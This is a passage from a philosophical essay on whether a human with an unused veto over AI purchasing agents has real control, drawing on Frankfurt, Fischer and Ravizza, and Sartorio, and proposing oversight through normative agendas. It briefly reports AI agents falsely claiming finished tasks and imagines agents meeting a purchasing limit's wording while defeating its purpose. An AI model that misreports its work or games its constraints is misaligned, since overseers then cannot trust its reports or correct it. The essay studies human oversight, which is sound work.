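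How much control an idle intervener has depends on the equipment. Many driving-school cars give the instructor a brake but no second steering wheel, so the instructor can stop the car from going left but can't make it go right. The director can likewise block a decision but can't replace it with another, so the veto falls short of full regulative control.

The student can also have more control than in Fischer's example. If the instructor would accept any legal route, the student can turn either way, and so has a good deal of regulative control as well as guidance control. The agents are in the same position for most of their decisions.

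Fischer also discusses a childhood memory of the philosopher Keith Wyma. At four, Wyma rode a bicycle without training wheels for the first time while his father ran alongside, hands resting lightly on him but not holding him up. He rode straight down the street, then wondered whether he had done it on his own. Wyma concludes that the success was his because he could have faltered, and his father would have had to steady him, but he didn't. Fischer doubts that this kind of leeway can make anyone responsible, because in the alternative scenario someone else takes over and the person escapes responsibility without choosing to.

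Whichever of them is right about the boy, the father wasn't riding the bicycle, but he largely controlled whether the ride ended in a crash. He had that influence because he kept running. If he had stopped at the corner to catch his breath, the boy would have ridden on exactly as before, and the father would have had no control for the rest of the street.

### The two Frankfurts

Frankfurt's two papers seem to disagree about people like the director, since an idle bystander, Black, makes no difference in the 1969 paper, while an idle driver is in control in the 1978 paper. Di Nucci thinks the papers are inconsistent, but the main argument is about what would have happened if Black had stepped in.

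Suppose Black wants Jones to kill Smith. To show that Jones couldn't have avoided it, Frankfurt needs Jones to kill Smith both when he decides for himself and when Black intervenes. But if Black intervenes by operating Jones's nerves, Jones can't correct or stop his body's movements, so by the 1978 account they aren't his actions. In that case Black, not Jones, kills Smith, using Jones much as a policeman uses a baton. Jones was also about to decide against the killing when Black took over, and Di Nucci asks what more he could have done to avoid it. If that counts as avoiding it, Jones could have done otherwise, and the principle Frankfurt attacked survives.

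Black could try to avoid taking over completely by grabbing the wheel just long enough to put Jones on the right exit, then letting him drive. Di Nucci argues that Jones was heading somewhere else, so he will turn back when he gets the chance. Black must then either keep grabbing the wheel, which amounts to driving, or go back to watching, which recreates the original situation.

If the director cancels a gasket order and the agents place ten smaller ones instead, the director faces much the same choice again. Changing the agents' target would solve the problem, but a veto alone doesn't give the director the power to do that.

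Di Nucci suggests that, on the 1978 account, Black takes part even when he does nothing, like the superhero who stood by while Ian shot Jen, and that both men therefore act, because Black could correct or stop Jones. The suggestion is tentative and appears only in a brief footnote, but if it is right, a director who is prepared and able to cancel bad orders has taken part in all 72,000.

The footnote's claim is hard to accept as it stands. If Jones shoots Smith while Black sits in the next room, "Black killed Smith" sounds false, even though "Black had made sure that Smith would die" sounds true. Black also fits Frankfurt's definition of guidance better than the director does, because Black would bring Jones back to the planned act, not merely stop him. So even if the claim is correct about Black, it needs to be weakened before it applies to a veto.

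One way to make the papers consistent is to choose Black's method carefully. A threat would leave Jones in charge of his movements, so he would still be acting, but he could defy it. Direct control of his nerves would prevent defiance, but Jones would no longer be acting. A potion that gave him an irresistible urge to kill might avoid both problems, since he would aim the gun and correct his aim himself while being unable to want anything else. Frankfurt lists that method too, and his 1978 account concerns who guides a movement, not where the desire came from.

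Di Nucci's *Avoiding and Alternate Possibilities* defends the 1969 case against Greg Janzen. It grants that Jones doesn't kill Smith if Black intervenes, but argues that avoiding something, unlike merely not doing it, has to be intentional. Someone who sleeps through a party doesn't attend it, but hasn't avoided it either. If Black takes over, Black, not Jones, brings it about that Jones is not the killer, so Jones hasn't avoided the killing and the principle fails after all. Di Nucci has argued on both sides of this question, which suggests that it is finely balanced.

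The conflict that matters for the director is between the bystander who makes no difference and the driver who is in control, and neither repair resolves it. It disappears once we separate the two questions Frankfurt was asking. In 1969 he asked whether Black's readiness to intervene reduces Jones's responsibility, and in 1978 he asked who is guiding a movement. Black can control whether the act takes place without changing Jones's responsibility. So the 1969 paper gives no reason to deny that the director has control, though it gives a good reason not to treat the director as the source of the orders.

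### Standby helpers

Both Frankfurt and his critics mostly assume that an idle intervener leaves Jones as he was. The philosopher Neil Levy denies that they are entitled to assume this. His paper *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* introduces the *Frankfurt enabler*, who stands ready to help someone do something if a signal comes.

Cova's *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* sets out Levy's main example. Jillian, a good swimmer, sees a child drowning. She has a pathological fear of deep water and would panic if she tried to reach the child, although she doesn't know how strong the fear is. A neurosurgeon has secretly implanted a chip in her brain and would use it to calm her if she decided to go in. She doesn't decide to, and the child drowns. She seems responsible for the death because she could have prevented it. Without the neurosurgeon, she could not have, and she would be at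 fault only for not trying, even though the neurosurgeon never intervenes in either case.

Levy argues that if an idle helper can give someone a capacity, we have no principled reason to assume that an idle opponent can't take one away. Jones might lose the capacities that make him responsible just because Black is standing by. Levy suspects that people overlook this because they picture the mind as wholly inside the person.

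Cova replies that the neurosurgeon may have given Jillian a new possibility but not a new ability. If she carried a potion that suppressed her phobia, she could save the child, but she wouldn't have the ability to do so until she drank it. Cova also thinks Frankfurt can do without the disputed assumption, because people who hear the story judge directly that Jones is responsible, without needing to compare his case with one in which Black is absent. Levy (2014), in *Countering Cova*, answers that his own objection undermines that direct judgment as well.

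The most useful reply here is Cova and Naar's distinction between general and specific abilities, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?* A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve, but lacks the specific ability until she has a racket, a ball and a court. Idle interveners easily change specific abilities, which depend on what would happen if the person tried here and now. They rarely change general ones, such as the ability to respond to reasons, just as packing a fragile glass in foam doesn't make it less fragile. On this view, Jones keeps what he needs to be responsible, and we can explain why people think he is responsible without assuming a prejudice about the mind.

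Cova and Naar also describe an idle intervener who resembles a veto-holder. This time Jillian has no phobia, but someone would prevent her from deciding to save the child if she showed any inclination to. She shows none, so the intervener does nothing. Cova and Naar judge that she is not responsible for failing to save the child, because she could not have done so. So Levy's critics also accept that a person who does nothing can change what someone else can do, and sometimes what they are responsible for.

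For the director, this agreement matters more than the remaining dispute. Suppose the agents can't recognize an illegal rebate in a supplier's contract, but the director could and would cancel the order. The company can then stay out of such deals because the director is watching, whereas without the director it could avoid them only by luck. Levy could say that the director adds to what the system is capable of, while Cova and Naar could say that the agents' own general abilities are unchanged and only the possible outcomes differ. On either description, the director's presence affected which purchases could go through, even though it didn't affect how the agents came to order 600 bearings.

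Levy's argument still doesn't show that the director is in charge. The neurosurgeon made it possible for Jillian to save the child, but had no control over whether she tried. He was waiting for a decision that she never made. A director who stands ready to approve a new supplier if the agents propose one is in the same position, and a veto gives the director no way to make them propose one.

The distinction between general and specific abilities also applies to directors. A director who knows the trade thoroughly but is on a 14-hour flight without internet access has the general ability to cancel a bad order but lacks the specific ability until landing. Frankfurt could stipulate that Black was always in a position to act, but a real director may not be. The distributor's 24-hour window covers one long flight, but an order placed at the start of a two-day trip out of contact will go through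 even if the director would have objected.

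## Whether the veto would respond to good reasons

A director who is awake, online and able to cancel any order might still cancel the wrong ones. They might reject a good supplier because of an old quarrel, or let a ruinous order through because it looked routine. The veto gives the director control only if its use depends on whether an order ought to be stopped. Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control is the most detailed account of how strong that dependence must be.

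They developed it to explain people's moral responsibility for their own acts, so it needs some adapting before we can use it to assess a veto over someone else's orders. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) says that a person has guidance control of an act if it comes from their own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A *mechanism* is whatever process leads to the act, such as deliberation, habit or an overwhelming craving. The director's way of reviewing orders counts as one, however careful or careless.

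### Weak, strong and moderate responsiveness

Responding to a reason involves *receptivity* (recognizing the reason) and *reactivity* (choosing and acting on it). A director who doesn't realize that 60,000 bearings is far too many lacks receptivity, while one who realizes it but lets the order go through to avoid an awkward phone call lacks reactivity.

A mechanism is *strongly* responsive if, whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognize that reason, choose to do otherwise and do it. No human who reviews 4,000 orders a month could meet this standard. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, reject it as too strict even for ordinary responsibility. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates why with a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong, could resist the temptation, and steals anyway. He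 is surely responsible even though he is not strongly responsive. Similarly, a director who dodges the phone call can't cite that failure as evidence that the order was out of their control.

Fischer and Ravizza (1992) had asked for much less in *The Inevitable*. A mechanism is *weakly* responsive if, in at least one possible situation with the same laws of nature, that kind of mechanism operates, the person has reason to do otherwise, and they do otherwise for that reason. A director who would cancel an order priced 10% above the market, but pass the same order at 30% or 50% above, is weakly responsive because one good response is enough. Nobody would want to rely on that director, though, and Fischer and Ravizza came to see such "strange patterns" as a reason to ask for more.

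Their final standard, *moderate* responsiveness, is stricter about recognizing reasons than about acting on them. The reasons a person recognizes must form a pattern that is grounded to some degree in reality and that an outsider could understand, given the person's values and beliefs. To check this, one can imagine asking the director whether they would cancel at 10% above the market price, at 30%, or if the supplier had bribed an official. Someone who accepts a 10% markup as sufficient reason to cancel should see that 30% is a stronger one. For reactivity, the capacity to act on reasons, a single possible case of acting on a sufficient reason is still enough. Fischer and Ravizza hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can act on one sufficient reason can act on any.

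Mele tests that claim with Fred, who is so afraid of leaving home that he has stayed indoors for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would leave if the house were on fire, so he meets the standard. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept this result. Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible, and they call him responsible for staying in, although they wouldn't blame him. Fischer later said he was open to a stricter rule, under which a response to such an extreme reason might not be enough.

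A director at the distributor who was like Fred would recognize every bad order but cancel only one that would bankrupt the company within a week. This director would also pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. They may have good reason to require so little, because they want to distinguish people who have some control over their conduct from people whose brains someone else is manipulating. But a company that relies on a veto to keep its costs down needs a director who would also cancel orders that are merely wasteful.

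The imagined interview has a different weakness, because the interviewer describes each problem to the director and nobody does that at work. A study by Peterson and Bowler, discussed in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, shows how much the ability to answer a question can differ from the ability to think of it unprompted. Among autistic participants who correctly answered an explicit question about what would have happened otherwise, only 44% also passed a task that seemed to require them to come up with the alternative situation themselves, compared with 76% in the comparison group. The paper argues that a person could therefore meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions without being responsible for some of their acts. That conclusion is debatable, but the difference between the two abilities matters for any reviewer. A director could answer questions about bribery very well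 and still never wonder whether the supplier on line 84 had bribed anyone.

### Making the mechanism one's own

Guidance control also requires the mechanism to belong to the person. Fischer and Ravizza think people make their mechanisms their own by "taking responsibility" for them, usually as they grow up. Their account requires the person to see that their choices have effects in the world, to accept that others may fairly praise or resent them for how they use that power, and to base this view of themselves on the evidence.

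The first condition excludes a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken, since he no longer sees the boat's direction as something he determines. It also excludes a director who believes that the cancel button does nothing, even if the button works. The third condition is hard to meet when a veto has gone unused. Someone who has never cancelled an order in 18 months hasn't seen a cancellation take effect, and may be relying on what the software vendor said during installation. Cancelling one harmless order and checking that the supplier received the notice would be better evidence that the button works.

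The second condition is more doubtful. Mele describes Phil, a philosopher who becomes convinced that nobody is responsible for anything, but otherwise lives much as before. On the original theory, Phil isn't responsible for what he does, because he doesn't accept that others may fairly resent him. Fischer has said he is willing to consider dropping the condition to avoid this result. If the condition should be dropped, a director can't disown the review just by insisting that the software is to blame.

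A company also cannot create ownership by having the director sign a form. Mecacci and colleagues argue that road users who have no fair opportunity to meet their obligations are less responsible for an accident. Someone who signs for 130 orders a day and has ten minutes to look at them could reasonably say that they had no fair opportunity either.

### Does the mechanism include the director?

All of this assumes we know which mechanism to test, and identifying it is the main difficulty at the distributor. When Fischer and Ravizza ask what a person would have done if the reasons had been different, they hold fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated. In their version of a Frankfurt-style case, Sam decides for himself to shoot a mayor, but his friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would take over if Sam wavered. We should therefore ask how Sam's deliberation would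 respond to reasons and ignore what the device would do, because it is a different kind of mechanism. They set Black aside in the same way.

If the agents order 600 bearings and the director does nothing, is the mechanism the agents alone, or the agents and the director together?

The case for *agents alone* follows Fischer and Ravizza's method closely. A stock threshold, a forecast and a comparison of suppliers produced the order. A cancellation would have introduced something new, much as Jack's device would have. Placing the director later in the process, between the order and the delivery, doesn't change this. Fischer and Ravizza describe a man named John who sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Someone nearby has a pen full of sharks and would release them if John jumped in. Fischer and Ravizza disregard the sharks, which stay in their pen, so they hold John responsible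 for not saving the child. They explicitly treat interventions that would come after a person's movement the same way as those that would come before it. On this approach, we would also disregard a director who would have stopped the delivery.

Suppose the agents can't recognize that a supplier uses forced labor, but the director could and would cancel an order for that reason. If the mechanism consists of the agents alone, purchasing doesn't respond to that reason, because the director's willingness to cancel isn't part of the mechanism.

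The case for *agents and director together* rests on the fact that the company openly made the 24-hour window part of its purchasing procedure, whereas Jack hid his device from Sam. If someone writes an angry letter, rereads it the next morning and posts it because they still mean every word, the rereading was part of how they decided, although it changed nothing. Similarly, a review that ends in no objection can be part of how the company decides. Purchasing then does respond to the reason against forced labor, because the process as a whole would stop the order.

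A director has a good claim to belong to the mechanism if they read the orders, but not if they never open the list. Applying the window to every order isn't enough, since Jack's device also monitors Sam the whole time. In the example of the letter, the night on the desk matters only if somebody reads the letter. If the writer oversleeps and posts the envelope unopened, the night only delays it.

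A director who relies on an independent alarm is harder to classify. The alarm checks every order, so it is part of the mechanism that actually operates, but the director's response to an alarm could either continue that mechanism or start another one. Fischer and Ravizza concede that they have no explicit criterion for telling mechanisms apart, and they rely on people agreeing about clear cases, which doesn't help with an unclear case like this one.

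The philosopher Carl Ginet proposed avoiding the problem by dropping mechanisms and asking about "the agent as he actually was", with all the dispositions he actually had. For the distributor, this would mean asking about the company as it actually was, including the director, who had a charged phone and would have answered it. Fischer liked the idea but suspected that the same difficulty would return, since one still has to say what belongs to the agent as he actually was. The difficulty does return for a company, because the bank would have blocked a payment to a sanctioned supplier, and it isn't obvious why the director belongs to the company's purchasing process and the bank's compliance software doesn't.

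The rule for excluding Jack may also be unsuited to this question. Fischer and Ravizza ignore Jack's device because they want to know whether *Sam* is responsible. If we want to know about Jack, we can't leave him out. We can use the rule to test whether the agents' process responds to reasons, but when we ask about the director, we should hold the director's own mechanism fixed.

The director who reads each order acts from a mechanism of review, and we can ask how that mechanism would respond to a bad order. The director who stopped looking in the second month acts from a different mechanism, the habit of leaving the list closed. Nothing in an order, however alarming, affects that habit. Unless the director hears about a purchase some other way, the habit isn't even weakly responsive to what the agents buy. On this approach, we can therefore judge the director without first settling where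 the company's mechanism ends.

If only the actual sequence counts, why should it matter how a mechanism *would* respond? *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* raises this question and offers an answer based on the philosopher David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. If the agents would have ordered fewer bearings had the forecast been lower, we learn that the forecast helped to produce the order. The same answer works for a director who reads the orders, because knowing when they would cancel an order helps explain why they let one through. It works poorly for a director who never looked, because their readiness to cancel gives no information about how the bearings came to be ordered. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio goes further and looks for sensitivity to reasons in the actual causes.

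### Four steps from a reason to a cancelled order

Moderate responsiveness is only a minimum standard, so a director whose review meets it might still stop very few bad orders. A company will also want to know how often a good reason to stop an order leads to a stop. To stop an order for a good reason, the director must notice the problem, recognize it as a reason to stop the order, decide to act, and cancel the order successfully. Experiments on human reviewers have measured real catch rates, but invented figures are enough to show how these steps combine.

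Suppose the chance of noticing is 0.5, of understanding 0.8, of deciding to act 0.9, and of the cancellation working 0.9. Each figure is conditional on the steps before it, so 0.8 is the chance that the director understands a problem they have already noticed. The chance that a good reason leads to a stop is then

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324,

or slightly less than one in three. None of the individual figures is that bad, and a manager who looked only at the last three might think the veto was in good shape.

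The condition on each figure matters when a company estimates it. An exercise that showed the director every bad order would probably find an understanding rate below 0.8, because it would include subtle problems that the director would never have noticed at work. Multiplying that lower rate by 0.5 would count the director's difficulty with subtle problems twice.

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, receptivity here is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and reactivity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This director is much better at acting on reasons than at recognizing them. A perfect cancel button would raise the overall chance of stopping a bad order only from 0.324 to 0.36, because it can't help with an order that the director never tries to cancel. With the existing button, raising the chance of noticing a problem from 0.5 to 0.75 would bring the total to 0.486. If the director noticed only one problem in ten, the total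 would be about 0.065, and a perfect button would raise it to 0.072, stopping less than one additional bad order in a hundred.

These figures also help interpret an empty cancellation log. If there had been one bad order in 18 months, the log would still be empty about two times in three. If there had been five, each with an independent chance of being stopped, it would be empty about one time in seven. With forty, the chance would be less than one in a million. So if auditors later found forty bad orders, they should conclude that the director's chance of stopping a bad order was much lower than 0.324, or that the misses weren't independent. For example, a weekly summary that always leaves out the supplier's ownership would hide the same problem all forty times.

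An average detection rate can also hide a weakness against one kind of bad order. Suppose half of all bad orders have the wrong quantity and half have a dangerous clause in the contract. The director notices 95% of the wrong quantities and 5% of the dangerous clauses, an average of 50%. With the other figures unchanged, the director would stop about 62% of the wrong quantities but only 3% of the dangerous clauses, so being good at spotting wrong quantities would give the director hardly any control over contract clauses. Fischer (2006), in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, makes a related point about responsibility. He thinks the mechanism needs a general power to respond to the very incentive that the person failed to act on, not just some general capacity to respond to reasons.

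### Whose reasons the orders follow

The agents, like the director, may respond to reasons. Suppose they act correctly on 95% of the reasons that matter to the director, and the director would catch 32.4% of the rest. Together they would get 96.6% right, so the veto adds 1.6 percentage points. If the agents managed only 60%, the veto would add 13 points. With good agents, the veto might add less than this calculation suggests, because their few mistakes could be harder to spot.

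When the agents already do what the director would want, whether the veto is merely insurance depends on why they do it. Suppose the director decides to stop buying from a region where factories use forced labor. If the agents change their orders once the director tells them, they are following the director's reasons, and the director has a form of control that doesn't rely on the veto. The veto is then insurance in case that control fails. If the orders change only because the director cancels them one by one, the director is controlling them through the veto, which is then no longer unused. And if the agents had never bought from the region because shipping from there was expensive, their orders would have matched the director's wishes by luck, and would stop matching them as soon as shipping became cheaper.

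The veto is more than insurance when the director has a reason that the agents lack. A director might learn at dinner that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. Until someone tells the agents, this news can affect that night's orders only if the director cancels some of them. In an 18-month period with no cancellations, the director either never had such a reason, always told the agents in time, or sometimes failed to act.

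"The director's reasons" is also ambiguous. Baum and colleagues discuss the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that meaningful control requires a system to track *normative* reasons, which count for or against an act, rather than whatever motivates the person in charge. Agents that favored a supplier because the director plays golf with its owner would be following the director's wishes, but this isn't the kind of control the company needs. Veluwenkamp also raises the difficulty that some normative reasons apply to everyone. If the agents refuse to buy stolen goods, they are following a reason that the director shares with everyone else, so their refusal doesn't show that the director is in control.

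Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from a person's role. A purchasing director has a duty to keep the company from running out of parts, which a passer-by doesn't have, even if the passer-by would agree that running out is bad. This connects the reasons to the director only through the job, so agents that follow what the role requires would serve the next director just as well. To know whether this director controls the agents, we still have to ask whether they would order differently if the director reached a different reasonable judgment about what the role requires.

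### Reasons that no single order reveals

Even an attentive director faces a problem, because some of the role's reasons concern the whole pattern of buying. The distinction between proximal and distal reasons comes from Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio. Mecacci's example is a self-driving car. It can follow the proximal reasons by braking, merging and yielding faultlessly while ignoring a distal one, the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

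Baum and colleagues give an example closer to office work, in which an AI agent manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. The agent has a good excuse for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns down a disproportionate number of them, and the professor neglects the people she is supposed to supervise. The agent also has a plausible reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, but after half a dozen such messages it has shared confidential work more widely than she would have allowed.

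A veto over single orders is badly suited to problems like these. Suppose one factory's share of the distributor's bearings rises from 20% to 70% over the 18 months. Spread over 72,000 orders, the increase averages less than a thousandth of a percentage point per order. The problem isn't visible in any single order, so even perfect attention to each one wouldn't raise the chance of noticing in the four-step calculation. If the director spotted the trend in an annual report, cancelling the next order would barely affect it.

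### Oversight before the agents act

Baum and colleagues therefore propose that people do much of their oversight before the agents act. The person in charge writes a *normative agenda*, which sets out what the agents are for, what they may and may not do, which broader considerations they should weigh, and when they must hand a decision back. The agents work within this agenda. Afterwards, the person reviews what happened and revises the agenda for the next round.

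The distributor's agenda might require the agents to keep parts in stock at a reasonable cost and forbid them to buy from sanctioned suppliers. It might state that the company aims to survive the loss of any one factory, and require the agents to consult the director before buying more than 40% of any part from one supplier. Every three months, the director would review supplier shares, costs and delivery times across all orders.

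This changes the director's place in the argument about mechanisms. If the agents choose a second factory because the agenda requires them to protect the company against the loss of the first, the director's reason helped to produce that order and is part of the actual sequence, even if we count only the agents as the mechanism. We can test the connection without waiting for a disaster by lowering the limit from 40% to 30% and seeing whether the agents spread their orders more widely. Baum and colleagues require this kind of covariation, and say that an agenda the agents don't respond to is only a statement of intent.

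The agenda also helps people notice the cases it describes. If the agents reliably hand these cases over, the chance of noticing one might rise from 0.5 to 0.95, and the overall chance of stopping a bad order from 0.324 to 0.616. But the agents may not be that reliable. Baum and colleagues cite a live test of AI agents by Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed they hadn't. Software independent of the agents should therefore calculate the suppliers' shares and trigger the handover. Baum and colleagues accept that, on their view, a company should put off deploying a high-risk agent if it can't be made to follow an agenda that people can inspect and revise.

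A fair objection to this proposal is that it credits the agenda with control and leaves little for the veto, which seems right for most of the 72,000 orders. The veto still matters for cases the agenda assigns to the director and for reasons nobody thought to write down. Baum and colleagues treat the two forms of oversight as complementary. In their own example, the agenda can't do everything because the professor discovers how much she cares about access for students only after the agent has turned many away.

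An agenda can also become outdated. If the director wrote it before the first order and hasn't looked at it since, the agents may be following reasons the director had when they knew much less about the business. The agents might also satisfy the agenda's wording but miss its purpose. For instance, they could keep every supplier below 40% by buying from three wholesalers that all get their bearings from the same factory. A director who inspected the deliveries could discover this and rewrite the limit to apply to factories, whereas cancelling one wholesaler's order would probably just lead the agents to buy from another.

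## The objection that only actual causes count

An agenda that the agents follow is one of the causes of what they buy, but an unused veto doesn't seem to cause anything. This suggests that the veto gives the director no control.

Imagine a second distributor across town. It runs the same agents on the same settings and buys from the same suppliers, but no human there can cancel an order. One Tuesday, the agents at both companies order 600 bearings from the same factory, because stock has fallen below the same threshold. The objection then goes as follows:

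1. How much control a person has over an outcome depends only on what actually brings that outcome about.
2. A company with a dormant veto and a company with no veto can share every actual cause of their orders.
3. Therefore a company with a dormant veto need not have any more human control over its orders than a company without one.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who thinks the director has some control must reject or amend a premise.

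The first premise generalizes Frankfurt's point that Black's readiness doesn't excuse Jones, because it doesn't explain what Jones did. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* discusses a general version by the philosopher David Palmer, on which a fact that is irrelevant to the causal explanation of a person's action is also irrelevant to their moral responsibility. Sartorio's *Causation and Free Will* (2016) is the most thorough attempt to build a theory on this idea. The theory's slogan is "no difference in freedom without a difference in the causal sequence", where "freedom" means the part of responsibility that concerns control rather than knowledge.

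Palmer and Sartorio are writing about people's responsibility for their own acts, so applying the idea to a director and someone else's purchases is a further step. Applying it this way is reasonable when we assign credit. If the bearings sell well, the director can't claim a bonus because they would have cancelled the order had the agents ordered 60,000. It is less reasonable when an insurer asks what would stop a ruinous order next month, and people who ask whether a human is in control often want to know the same thing.

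### A button that has been dead for a year

Suppose a software update disconnected the director's cancel button at the end of the sixth month. The button still appears on the screen, but it does nothing, and nobody knows because nobody has pressed it. In the 12 months since, the agents have placed 48,000 orders. The director has read every one and found nothing to object to.

On Frankfurt's readiness view, the director lost control on the day of the update. If only actual causes count, nothing seems to have changed, because the agents placed each order for the same reasons they would have had if the button had worked.

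The readiness view gives the more credible answer to whether the director still had control over purchasing, even though it implies that a fault can end someone's control without altering a single order. Suppose the steering and brakes of Frankfurt's coasting driver fail at the top of a long, straight hill, and she finds out at the first bend, when she turns the wheel and nothing happens. She would say she lost control at the top of the hill, not at the bend. Likewise, if the director tried to stop an order for 60,000 bearings in the eighteenth month and it went out anyway, the company would say the problem began with the update.

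The objection is right about the narrower question of why a company made a particular decision. An auditor who wants to know why the company bought 600 bearings in the ninth month doesn't need to ask whether the veto button worked.

The director's sincere belief that the button worked doesn't help either. Sartorio's *Replies to Critics* (2018) discusses someone who presses a button to hear it squeak and thereby destroys a village. Whether this person knew what the button did greatly affects their responsibility, but not the chain of causes between the button and the village. Similarly, ignorance may excuse the director for not having the veto button repaired, but it doesn't affect whether the button worked.

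Even a theory on which only actual causes matter can take account of the fault. In another of Sartorio's cases, a man witnesses an attack and decides not to call the police, unaware that the phone lines are down. Sartorio holds him responsible for his decision, but not for the fact that nobody called, because the dead lines prevented any call. What his decision brings about depends on the state of a telephone network he never uses. So if a director knowingly lets a ruinous order through, the state of the button can affect what that decision brings about, even though nobody presses it. (Whether failing to veto is ever a cause is a separate difficulty.)

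Franklin (2016), in a review also titled *Causation and Free Will*, explains the general principle with one of Sartorio's examples. Someone switches a train from one route to another. If both routes lead to station X, the switch affects how the train gets there but arguably doesn't cause it to arrive. If the original route led to station Y, the switch would cause the arrival at X. Whether the switch is a cause therefore depends partly on where the unused route leads.

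A properly connected cancel button can fail in the same way. If the agents replace a cancelled order with several smaller ones, cancelling only changes how the goods reach the warehouse. We should therefore call a button "live" only if pressing it keeps the goods out of the warehouse.

### Reasons that were absent

Whether the two distributors share every cause depends on what can be a cause. Sartorio's most distinctive claim is that the causes of a free act include the absence of reasons to refrain from it.

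In Sartorio's main example, Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but would have refrained had he learned that Furt had five children to support. A second man, Insensitive Frank, shoots his own enemy from the same motive, but would have done so whatever he learned about children. If we list only the motives that were present, the two men's acts have similar causes, although only Frank responds to reasons. On Sartorio's account, the absence of children helped cause Frank's choice but not Insensitive Frank's. More generally, a person is sensitive to reasons when they act partly on the basis of the absence of sufficient reasons to refrain, for a suitably wide range of such reasons.

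A less violent example is Ann, a prudent driver. She drives on partly because the road continues ahead and partly because no ambulance is coming. Sartorio maintains that this describes what Ann is doing now, not just how she would behave if an ambulance were coming.

An attentive director is much like Ann. The director reads the order for 600 bearings and sees that the price is close to the market, the quantity fits demand and the supplier is not on any sanctions list. They find no reason to stop the order, so they let it stand. If the veto button works, that judgment is part of why the order survives the 24-hour window. The company across town has no comparable cause, so the two companies don't share every cause and the second premise is false of them.

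An inattentive director has never opened the list, so nothing about the order explains why they leave it alone. Unless the agents behave differently because they expect a veto, this company's orders have the same causes as those of the company across town, and the second premise is true.

Combining the director's attention with the state of the button gives four cases:

| | Button live | Button dead |
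|---|---|---|
| Director attentive | The director finds no reason to stop the order, which is part of why it stands | The director finds no reason to stop the order, but it would have stood anyway |
| Director inattentive | The director could stop the order, but plays no part in its standing | The director could not stop the order and plays no part in its standing |

The cancellation log is empty in all four cases. In three of them, the chance of stopping a bad order is zero, because a dead button rules out the last step in the calculation and total inattention rules out the first.

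Causing the orders isn't enough for control. Suppose the company required approval for each order, and the director clicked "approve" 130 times a day without reading anything. Each click would be an actual cause of an order, but the director's judgment would have no more influence over which orders went through than if they had never logged in. Sartorio's account handles this case well, because neither the presence nor the absence of reasons to refuse affects the clicking.

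### Whether an absence can cause anything

Moya Espí's *Reasons sensitivity, causes and counterfactuals* calls the claim that absences can be causes "highly contentious". The lack of a sprinkler may help explain why a room burned, but many philosophers would say that only the electrical fault caused the fire.

The objection applies even to the attentive director. Reading and judging an order are ordinary events, but when silence counts as consent, they don't help cause the order to go through, because the agents have already sent it. The director's judgment matters only because it leads to no cancellation, which is another absence. If absences can't cause anything, the director's reading merely accompanies the delivery of the bearings, and the same causes operate at both distributors.

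If absences can't be causes, Sartorio falls back on the philosopher Phil Dowe's notion of *quasi-causation*. The lack of a sprinkler quasi-caused the fire if something else, such as the electrical fault, caused it and a sprinkler would have prevented it by interfering with that process. The lack of a stuffed animal in the room didn't quasi-cause the fire, because a stuffed animal wouldn't have prevented it.

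At the distributor, the agents' order caused the delivery. Suppose the order details would have revealed any forced labor at the factory. An attentive director with a working button would have cancelled the order if they had seen forced labor, so its absence quasi-caused the delivery. If the button did not work or the director never looked, the bearings would have arrived even if the factory had used forced labor, so its absence was as irrelevant to the delivery as the absence of a stuffed animal was to the fire. Dowe's test therefore distinguishes the attentive director with a working button from the other cases.

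Sartorio adds that some relation, whatever we call it, must explain why some absences clearly bear on people's responsibility and others don't. This seems right, because someone who insisted that only positive events count would have to say that a director who carefully reads 130 orders a day contributes no more than one who has never logged in. The company could satisfy this person by adding an "approve" button and having the attentive director click it after each order. But the director would make the same judgments with or without the button, so it would be strange if the director's control depended on clicking it.

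Another complaint is that the account counts far too many absences as causes. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* gives the example of someone who stays at home for the weekend because no interesting films are showing. On this account, the absence of violent intruders would also be a cause. According to the paper, there is no good way to separate the relevant absences from the irrelevant ones. This is less of a problem for a director than for a general theory of free will, because a director's duties determine which absences are relevant. Those duties include checking for sanctioned suppliers, for example, but not for meteor strikes.

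### The return of "would have"

Dowe's test depends on what a sprinkler *would have* done, so the defenders of actual causes seem to rely on the kind of claim they wanted to exclude. Clarke (2018) argues in *Free will, causation, and absence* that the absence of a reason can help to cause someone's conduct only because the person has the power to recognize that reason and act on it. If Clarke is right, sensitivity to reasons still depends on what a person could do.

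Sartorio largely accepts this. On Sartorio's view, counterfactuals may matter, but only by helping to determine what the actual causes are. The first premise of the objection should then say that control depends only on the actual causes *and on whatever makes them causes*. This version is much more plausible, but it no longer supports the claim that a dead button changes nothing, because whether the button works helps to determine whether the director's judgment was part of why an order stood.

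Some differences in what people would have done may also be differences in their actual states of mind. Suppose two directors both believe on Tuesday morning that the orders are fine. One would change their mind on seeing an order for 60,000 bearings, and the other would go on trusting the agents. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* draws on the functionalist theory of mind, which holds that a belief is partly defined by its causal role, including what would revise it. On that theory, the two directors would be in different states of mind on Tuesday morning, before either had seen a bad order.

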